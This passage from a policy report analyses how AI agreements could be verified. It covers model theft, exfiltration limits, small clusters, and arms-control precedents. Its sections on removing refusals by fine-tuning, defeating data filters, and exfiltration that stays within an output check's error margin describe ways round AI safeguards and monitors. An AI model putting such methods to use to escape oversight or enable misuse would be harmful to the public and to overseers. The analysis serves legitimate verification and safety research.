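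| GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

In cyber, where the lag matters most for security, UK AISI found that open models' lag had narrowed. It was between 6 and 10 months for earlier open models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

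These measurements roughly indicate how much a thief would gain from a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for a closed model already on sale, since the thief could download an open model about as good within four to ten months. It might be right for a model that a company had kept to itself, because the table compares open models only with those that outsiders can test and so doesn't measure the lag behind unreleased ones. The lag could also grow if American companies managed to stop distillation, which would make theft more attractive.

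Open release limits how far a certificate can rule out misuse. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Inspecting datacenters would not have prevented this. But open models matter less to a regime like MAIM than secret copies do, because a state can hardly build a monopoly on a model that all its rivals can download.

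### How many copies a small cluster can run

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 chips. AI servers usually contain eight chips, so the practical minimum is 16, which leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At 16 chips per copy, 100 H100s could run six copies and 1,000 could run 62. The same chips could run fewer copies of a larger model. If Kimi K3 took up 2.8 terabytes, at 8 bits per weight, each copy would need five servers, or 40 chips, and 100 chips could run only two copies.

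Each copy can work on many tasks at once, however, so there can be more AI workers than copies. Cankaya and colleagues assumed 2,000 tokens a second per chip when they estimated how much data an owner could smuggle out. If each worker produces 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads, one such chip could support 40 workers.

| H100-equivalents | Separate copies of a one-terabyte model | Workers at 50 tokens a second |
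|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 40,000 |
| 1.19 million (Anthropic at the end of 2025) | About 74,000 | About 48 million |

The last column is an upper limit. A chip reaches such speeds only when it handles many requests at once, and long research tasks use so much memory that fewer fit. H100-equivalents measure computing power but not memory, so the number of copies would differ on other chips. A leading company also uses much of its capacity to serve customers and train new models. But even with only a tenth of its chips running AI researchers, Anthropic could have run about 120 times as many as a 1,000-chip cluster.

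Even a small cluster could run a worrying number of AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues described an intelligence recursion with 10,000 of them, and at the speeds assumed here, 250 chips could run that many. But the researchers would need other chips for their experiments, and a small cluster would not have enough, which is why a bid for dominance should take a large fleet.

The calculation also shows a gap in MIRI's draft agreement, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. A cluster of that size is just large enough to run a leading model, though much too small to train one. Scher and colleagues based the limit on training, and their agreement is supposed to take effect before any model is dangerous to run. Barnett thinks that if it took effect too late, inspectors would have to find and monitor even the small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

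### Whether the owner stays ahead

A common reply to worries about theft is that a stolen model is fixed at the date of the theft while its owner keeps improving the original, so the thief has an outdated tool within a year or so. In an open race this is largely right, even if the model can do AI research, provided that the owner uses it for research too. If compute is the bottleneck, the owner will make faster progress because it has more compute, and the thief will fall further behind every month.

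An agreement may prevent a model's owner from handing all its AI research to the model. MAIM is supposed to deter states from doing this, so a state that complied would keep people in charge of the research, and progress would stay at something like a human pace. The holder of a hidden copy would not have that limit. Barnett stresses that a model capable of automating AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without another large training run.

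Whether a small cluster could overtake a large, law-abiding laboratory depends on how tightly compute limits research. Suppose the cluster has 1% of the laboratory's compute and its stolen model is six months behind. In the earlier table, with *ρ* at −0.4, the cluster advances at 6% of the laboratory's normal speed and never catches up. At −0.1, it advances at up to ten times the laboratory's normal speed and closes the gap in about three weeks. The second case is extreme, but the evidence does not exclude it. The holder could also make up some of the distance by altering the stolen model, which takes less compute than training a new one.

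So the argument that thieves fall behind is weakest when everyone else follows the rules. A complete freeze would make it weaker still, because the stolen model would never become outdated. Until a model can do most AI research by itself, a leak mainly gives its holder a good tool for some months. Once a model can do that, a certificate for the declared datacenters would provide much less assurance unless inspectors could also find clusters of a few hundred chips, which are hard to detect even when nobody is hiding them.

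### What slows a leak

The most direct safeguard against theft over a network is a limit on how much data can leave the datacenter. This works well for a site that only trains models, which has little reason to send out anything large, but a site that serves the public has to send out text. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 16 bits, the legitimate traffic is 6.4 gigabits a second. A limit high enough to allow that traffic would also allow a terabyte to leave in about 21 minutes.

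A second safeguard therefore checks whether the declared model would have produced the outgoing text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes such checks to stretch a covert theft "from minutes and hours to days and years". At Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, the 21-minute theft would take a little over two days. With checks a hundred times as strict, it would take about 230 days.

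Both safeguards mainly slow a leak. A limit on outgoing data may set off an alarm only if someone exceeds it. The output check can detect a careless thief, because altered text will not match the model's, but not one whose changes stay within the check's margin of error. Neither would detect an employee carrying out a drive. If the owner makes the copy, the safeguards help only when inspectors control the equipment.

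Slowing a leak is still useful. If a theft takes 230 days, inspectors who visit every 30 days will have seven chances to notice it before the whole file has been copied. By then the model will also be nearly eight months old, and one of similar quality may be free to download.

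## How far fine-tuning can take an exempt model

As Abecassis warned, a model can become more capable after inspectors test it. How much this matters for an exempt model depends on what the later changes achieve. Removing its refusals lets people use it for harmful tasks it could already do. Training in a narrow field, such as virology, can supply knowledge that its developer left out. Improving its general ability helps it with long and unfamiliar tasks, including AI research. Small groups planning an attack would benefit most from the loss of refusals and from narrow knowledge. A state has its own virologists and can train a model that never refuses, so its rivals should worry mainly about general ability. Hacking is an exception among narrow skills, because a model that could disable a nuclear arsenal would threaten the balance of power even if it could do little else.

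### Removing refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody has found a way to make that training permanent once other people have the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. They rated the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). For each combination, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model's most harmful result was above 0.74, even for the five models that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

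Developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their methods withstand thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Methods that try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead, and researchers have undone some of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

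A certificate for a state's project therefore cannot depend on what its models refuse to do. If a model refused to do AI research during an inspection, its owner could remove that refusal the same afternoon.

### Adding knowledge in a narrow field

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology.

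O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology papers. The filter withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier defences had. But the attack was still small, using one token for every 1,800 in the original training and taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Someone with 16 such chips could repeat it in roughly two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filter would withstand months of fine-tuning. A shortage of suitable text might slow an attacker, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much.

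O'Brien and colleagues also found an easier way round the filter. The filtered models could answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. A second defence prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence they tested.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) got better results by removing individual tokens from the training data than by removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold cut in compute. Restoring the medical knowledge after token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as restoring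 it after unlearning. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. If this continues at the scale of leading models, filtering will be a relatively smaller obstacle to attackers as models grow.

### Raising general ability

OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of this kind before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget for chips, who could not build such a model but could train it much further. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

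Rewarding the model for answering unsafe requests cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on three of four internal tests. The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, could break into the simulated networks without hints.

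The hacking version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised hacking training added little. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)).

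The study is less reassuring for a rival state, because it left out AI research. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. They also admitted that their training sets were small and their tools basic. Open models have since improved considerably. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building working attacks on recent flaws in a browser engine, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported a similar fine-tuning test before release.

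DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how much reinforcement learning can add to a model that has had little of it. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 mainly by training it on problems whose answers a computer could check. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%. In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek estimated that the extra training cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million hours, so the extra training used about 5% as much chip time.

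Copying the skill took even less compute. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's first reasoning model at competition mathematics.

Further training seems to add most when a developer has left easy gains unused, a situation Casper and colleagues call a capability overhang. If so, inspectors should be more wary of a model that has had little reinforcement learning than of one that has had a lot and gets the same test scores, because the first has more room to improve.

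The best-known estimates of how much models can improve after training are based on an earlier generation of models. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning, tools and better prompting, and found that most of these techniques improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Leading developers now do much of this work before release, so a new model may gain less from the same techniques afterward. But new techniques keep appearing, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training.

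### More time for each problem

As Daley noted, a model can also gain abilities without new training through inference scaling, which means using more computation when it runs, for example to write out more intermediate steps or make several attempts. MIRI's draft does not limit this, because its definition of training covers only processes that change a model's weights.

Wallace and colleagues found that extra computation did not always help. Asking the biology model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its scores, because voting doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. Repeated attempts at hacking were more promising, because an attacker can tell when one has worked. The researchers estimated that 367 attempts per professional-level challenge would raise the success rate to 75%. An attacker might manage that many while searching published code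 for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

AI research is more like searching published code, because researchers can measure whether a new method trains a model faster. But each attempt and each measurement takes chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 chips could support 640 AI workers. If every problem took 367 attempts, they would solve problems no faster than two workers who always succeeded the first time. Barnett suggests that if dangerous amounts of inference scaling need a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on clusters that inspectors already monitor.

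### How rules treat an altered model

In the European Union, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model has legal duties, such as documenting how it trained the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

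DeepSeek's count of chip hours implies that another company could have turned V3 into R1 using far less than a third of V3's training compute. Scher and colleagues give rounded totals of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, which would put the change close to the one-third threshold. Either way, the rule was designed to assign legal duties, and it would be a poor test of whether an altered model had become dangerous.

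MIRI's draft is much stricter. It would limit further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. They accept that governments could not stop people from using these models, but think governments could prevent large modifications.

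The draft exempts small clusters from inspection, which makes the limit on further training harder to enforce. Sixteen H100-equivalents running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year (16 × 1.26 × 10^22), so they would reach the limit in about six months. The table compares this with other amounts of training.

| Further training | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
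| Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 worked solutions | 26 minutes |
| The attack that O'Brien and colleagues' filter withstood | About 2 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP, above which MIRI's draft requires approval | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for altering older models | 6 months |
| DeepSeek's extra training for R1 | Just over a year |
| $1 million of chip time at $2 an hour | 3.6 years |
| A third of the compute for gpt-oss-120b | 8 years |

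The limit of 10^23 FLOP is only about 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. Whether that is enough to make a model dangerous depends on the model. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could have used several times the limit and would still have gained little hacking ability, whereas R1's extra training used only about twice the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because that many would take two years to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed. At that rate, the same chips could reach the limit for altering older models in about ten weeks. Regulators would also have to add up the computation used in successive runs on the same model, or an owner could split one large alteration into ten that needed no approval.

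Memory is a more serious obstacle for the owner of a small cluster. Training every weight of a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Rahman estimates that 16 H100s can fully train a model of only about 91 billion weights, while V3 has 671 billion. The owner could instead use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. LoRA is enough to remove refusals, but it is less certain that LoRA could reproduce a gain as large as R1's on such a small cluster.

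### Allowing for later changes

Inspectors could limit clearance to models that fall well short of the red line. Suppose they require a margin equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning and tools can immediately provide the equivalent of a tenfold increase. The remaining factor of ten would last about two years if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, and one year if they cut it tenfold.

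With a wide margin, inspectors would reject many harmless models. Barnett goes furthest, classing a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that is. Inspectors would also struggle to measure the margin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Inspectors could fine-tune each model themselves, as OpenAI did, but that would be expensive and would show only what current methods can achieve. A sudden improvement as large as R1's could exceed the whole margin.

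Another option is to certify a whole family of models, meaning the original and everything made from it. If one descendant crossed the red line, the whole family would lose its certificate. Casper and colleagues describe techniques that can reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, or test whether two models were trained independently, which would help inspectors trace a dangerous model to its source. But there are already thousands of modified models, and testing each one against tampering would take a lot of compute. Honest users would also lose their certificate because of a stranger's actions.

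Family certificates work best for closed models, because the developer can withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A descendant that someone keeps secret would escape the system. So would any improvement from inference scaling, because inference scaling leaves the weights unchanged. A distilled model might also escape, because it has its own weights.

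For a regime like MAIM, it makes more sense to check what the chips are running. A fine-tuned model would fail the re-run check described earlier because its outputs would not match those of the approved weights, so the owner would need hidden chips to use it widely. The records would also show how much computation an approved model was using, but not always what the computation was for.

This check is intrusive, and it would miss changes that need only a few chips, such as removing refusals or adding narrow knowledge. Governments could lower the limit for unmonitored clusters, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. The limit would have to be four for an alteration of 10^23 FLOP to take two years at 40% of rated speed. Four H100s also couldn't hold a one-terabyte model. But four H100s cost about $125,000, which many universities and small companies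 can afford, and inspectors would already have trouble finding undeclared clusters of 16.

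## How sure a deterring state must be: the record of imperfect verification

Governments have signed arms control treaties for decades without being certain that the other side would comply. In the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it expected to detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Reagan administration officials thought this standard was too weak, because they believed the Soviet Union would also break rules when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring those violations would be politically damaging. They demanded "effective" verification, which would detect those violations too.

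Woolf found that the two standards sounded much alike once the administration was defending its own treaty. Paul Nitze, one of its arms control advisers, gave the best-known definition of effective verification at the Senate's 1988 hearings on the INF Treaty. He called verification effective if a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. He promised senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

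This standard requires, as the earlier inequality states, that inspection, analysis and response together take less time than breakout. It also concerns the size of a violation, a question raised in the preface to a 1985 book on verification from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm: "what scale of evasion would be militarily significant?"

New START allowed ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles and bombers. *New START and Verification* (2011), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes a calculation by Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists. If Russia secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random inspections would have about a 65% chance of exposing it. If it did so on 20%, the chance would be 89%. The United States could accept a one-in-three chance of missing the smaller violation for a year because,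 as Oelrich argued, 10% more warheads would make no real military difference.

Robert Gates, then defense secretary, told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" because of the inspections and because American forces could survive an attack and adapt. Even if the United States had been wrong about a few hundred warheads, it would still have had submarines at sea.

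A state relying on an AI certificate may have no such cushion. The nearest equivalent is a strong AI programme of its own. If its rival is a year behind, a hidden project must make up that year before it becomes a threat, so the leader can tolerate weaker monitoring. For a state that is level or behind, the same undetected project could be decisive. The confidence a state needs therefore depends partly on its position, so two states could reasonably disagree about whether the same certificate is good enough.

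According to a 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal, an administration that cannot verify a treaty effectively should say so, but may still sign if the treaty serves the national interest.

### What nuclear inspectors aim for

Nuclear inspectors set their detection probabilities in advance, at less than 100%. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as the "high" level and 20% as the "low" one, with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate. These are planning figures for sampling, and the real chance of detection can be lower because an instrument may miss a shortfall in a container.

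The agency calculates how many items to measure with the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)),

where *N* is the number of items, *D* the smallest number a thief would have to empty, and *β* the accepted chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 100 containers with one kilogram of plutonium in each. A state that wanted a significant quantity, eight kilograms, would have to empty at least eight.

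| Chance of finding an empty container | Containers to measure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 26 |
| 100% | 93 |

The last row comes from counting, since all the containers in a sample of 92 could be full. Moving from 90% to certainty would more than triple the work.

The agency also has goals for how soon it should detect a theft: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran (2005) notes in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the experts who proposed numerical goals in 1977 called them guidelines, not requirements. Inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because the agency is short of money and member states resist.

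The one-month goal puzzled Cochran because the agency itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. That estimate is realistic. Cochran reckons that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even immediate detection would leave too little time for the agency to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work.

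The nuclear regime therefore fails the timing test for its most dangerous materials. States have lived with this partly because a first bomb does not give its owner dominance over countries that have hundreds. Another reason is that the estimate of seven to ten days assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and intelligence agencies have other chances to notice those preparations. Neither reason applies fully to AI. A successful bid for dominance through AI would matter far more than a first bomb, and a country with a large commercial AI industry already has most of the equipment.

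### What inspectors missed, and for how long

In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered its secret enrichment programme only in mid-1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the United Nations gave the inspectors much wider powers. By then the work had gone on for most of a decade.

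In November 1990, inspectors correctly found that all of Iraq's declared reactor fuel was present. Their finding gave no warning that Iraq had already begun a crash programme to extract the uranium from that fuel for a weapon, as it admitted in 1995.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the reform that followed. Safeguards had in practice focused on declared material in declared facilities. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 required states that accepted it to report more of their nuclear activities, open more places to inspectors and simplify inspectors' visas.

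A hidden cluster near a declared datacenter would pose the same visibility problem, but inspectors would have much less time to solve it. The reform took six years to agree. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will fall about 730-fold in that time. Copying could shorten the time further, because a secret AI project might begin with a finished model, whereas Iraq had to build its enrichment equipment piece by piece and had produced very little enriched uranium by 1991.

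In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of a false declaration within months. In May 1992, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and analysed the particles. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, which then builds up at a known rate, so inspectors could date the separation from the proportions of the two. The results indicated several operations over about three years. The agency knew that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

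The response was much less successful. When the agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes".

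AI inspectors would lack the physical evidence that helped in North Korea. Computation leaves no residue that dates a training run years later, so inspectors would depend on records made at the time, such as the hashes from network taps. They would also have to act faster. In North Korea, fourteen years passed between the false declaration and the first nuclear test, but AI software, unlike plutonium, can be multiplied by copying.

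The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, many of them at institutes with a civilian purpose. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's extent only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

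Biological work resembles AI in how visible it is, as Fujimoto and Benz noted, and in how easily it can be copied, because a small stolen culture can grow into a large stock. A closed state kept a very large workforce quiet about such work for 14 years, so employees may not reveal a secret AI project either, especially if AI does most of the research and the project needs far fewer people. The main difference is that AI projects need specialised chips and a lot of power, which at least give inspectors something to look for.

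Late discovery does less harm when the forbidden project is slow. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which was still unfinished. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, credits this outcome to persistent diplomacy, which made up for the treaty's thin verification provisions. Wasil and colleagues recount how an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The main enrichment plant was still under construction, so other states had years to apply sanctions and negotiate. They would have comparable time to respond to an AI project only if inspectors noticed it while its owner was still collecting chips or building the datacenter.

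Confidence also fades when inspections stop. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were eliminated. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable, and says that the United States learned only after 2010 of the conduct it later accused Russia of. Russia denied violating the treaty, which collapsed in 2019.

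### Why states refuse to show more

More inspection would have helped in most of these cases, but states often have good reasons to refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, without giving the rival information it could use to attack. They found that this trade-off obstructed agreements in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. They calculate that those three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

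Thielmann gives the example of mobile missiles, which survive a war by staying hidden. The United States needed to know how many the Soviet Union had, but the Soviet Union could not let it track their positions. START I let the United States check the number without tracking the missiles. Up to 30 American monitors watched the factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet crews periodically displayed missiles in the open for satellites to photograph.

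The number of datacenters is harder to disclose without revealing their locations, because datacenters cannot move. A declaration that lists each site, with its power supply and cooling, would help saboteurs as much as inspectors. MAIM's proponents might not mind, because they want projects to remain vulnerable. But a state that exposed its datacenters first could lose them, and its rival could then make its own bid for dominance. The two states would therefore have to exchange information in matched steps. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

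The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties: how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the rest of the economy. Military and civilian uses of uranium centrifuges are hard to tell apart, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the machines sit in a few separate plants. AI's uses are also hard to tell apart, and AI is widely integrated into both the armed forces and the economy, which is why Vaynman and Volpe later placed it in their "dead zone".

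Past negotiators found two partial ways around the problem. One was to ban only what outsiders could see. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need, so in 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground testing continued for decades. Similarly, an AI agreement that covered only very large datacenters would be easier to verify because outsiders could see them, but it would leave smaller datacenters unrestricted.

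The other was to build instruments for answering a single question. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could confirm key properties of weapons plutonium without showing inspectors the secret measurements. The sealed computing facility in Cankaya's design applies the same idea to AI. Mayhew and colleagues report that the effort lost political momentum before its members had settled how to authenticate the equipment. Cankaya's design addresses that problem by using separate computers for each party, but no two rival states have tried this yet.

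### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons are the nearest precedent for arms that anyone can copy. No treaty limits how many a state may have, and nobody has found a practical way to count them.

EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, shows what can happen when a cyberweapon leaks. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack, which Washington and London blamed on North Korea, used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Russia's NotPetya attack used it in June, so two American rivals had used the tool within eleven weeks of its publication. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, which protected those who installed it. A leaked AI model would be harder to neutralise, because no single repair would remove its abilities.

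Governments have had slightly more success with rules about conduct. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their countries would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement had no inspections, so each country relied on its own intelligence and on companies that noticed break-ins. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can explain at most part of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

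This kind of monitoring works because victims of hacking can find traces on their own computers. A secret AI project may harm nobody until it succeeds, leaving no victim to report it. But AI is easier to control in another respect, because a bid for dominance should need a large number of chips, while a hacker can work from a laptop. The cyber record is therefore a good guide to how hard it is to contain leaked models, but probably too pessimistic a guide to how hard it is to find the projects that MAIM is meant to deter.

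### Acting on a false alarm

Inspectors can also correct false alarms. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration warned of powerful Soviet laser weapons. According to Thielmann, American scientists who visited the suspected site at Sary Shagan in 1989 concluded that the administration had vastly exaggerated what the lasers could do. The mistake had fed fears of Soviet strength, but nobody had attacked the site.

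In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. United Nations inspectors returned that November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

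Iraq destroyed many of its weapons secretly in 1991, so it could not prove that they were gone. A government that erased a dangerous model would have the same problem, even if inspectors had watched. An AI project would also be harder to inspect than Iraq was, and a breakout might happen faster, so a rival would have even more reason not to wait for inspectors to finish.

The earlier false-alarm example shows why one alarm is poor grounds for an attack. In that example, 1 project in 100 was cheating, and inspectors caught 90% of the cheats but wrongly accused 5% of the honest projects. Both inspection rates match the 2001 nuclear figures. The table applies them to 10,000 projects, 100 of them cheating, and adds further checks.

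| Evidence against a project | Cheats flagged | Innocent projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Fails two independent checks | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Fails three independent checks | 73 | 1 | 98% |
| Fails two checks, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

If states sabotaged every project that failed one check, they would wreck five to six harmless projects for each real violator. If they required a second failure, about three in four targets would be violators, but 19 of the 100 violators would escape instead of 10. Under the earlier deterrence condition, the threat could then deter gains of at most about four times the possible loss, instead of nine times, even if everything else worked.

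As the last row shows, a second check is worth much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two satellite studies that both mistake a steady commercial load for a training run are worth little more than one. Before the Iraq war, nearly all the intelligence about mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, known as Curveball, so the many later reports added little to the first. A good second check would draw on different evidence. For example, re-running recorded work could test an alarm based on power use.

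The result also depends on how common cheating is. If one project in five were cheating, a project that failed a single check would have an 82% chance of being guilty. Governments have to guess this share, and a government that already distrusts its rival will guess high. Iraq had cheated before, which made weak evidence look stronger.

Even a government that accepts the 15% figure might attack after one failed check. On these numbers, attacking is worthwhile if missing a violator would be more than five and a half times as bad as destroying a harmless project, and leaders who fear permanent domination could easily believe that. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued after the September 2001 attacks that the United States should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. After two independent failures, attacking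 would be worthwhile even if missing a violator were only a third as bad as destroying a harmless project. The second check therefore matters most to governments that judge the relative harm to be between these two thresholds, because they would attack after two failures but not after one.

The second check would add 14 days to the 74 in the earlier example, making the response too late if breakout took 80 days. An agreement could reduce this time pressure by requiring the owner to pause the suspected work until the check is complete. A harmless project would lose two weeks of computing. If the owner refused to pause, its rival would have better grounds to prepare for sabotage than it had after the first alarm.
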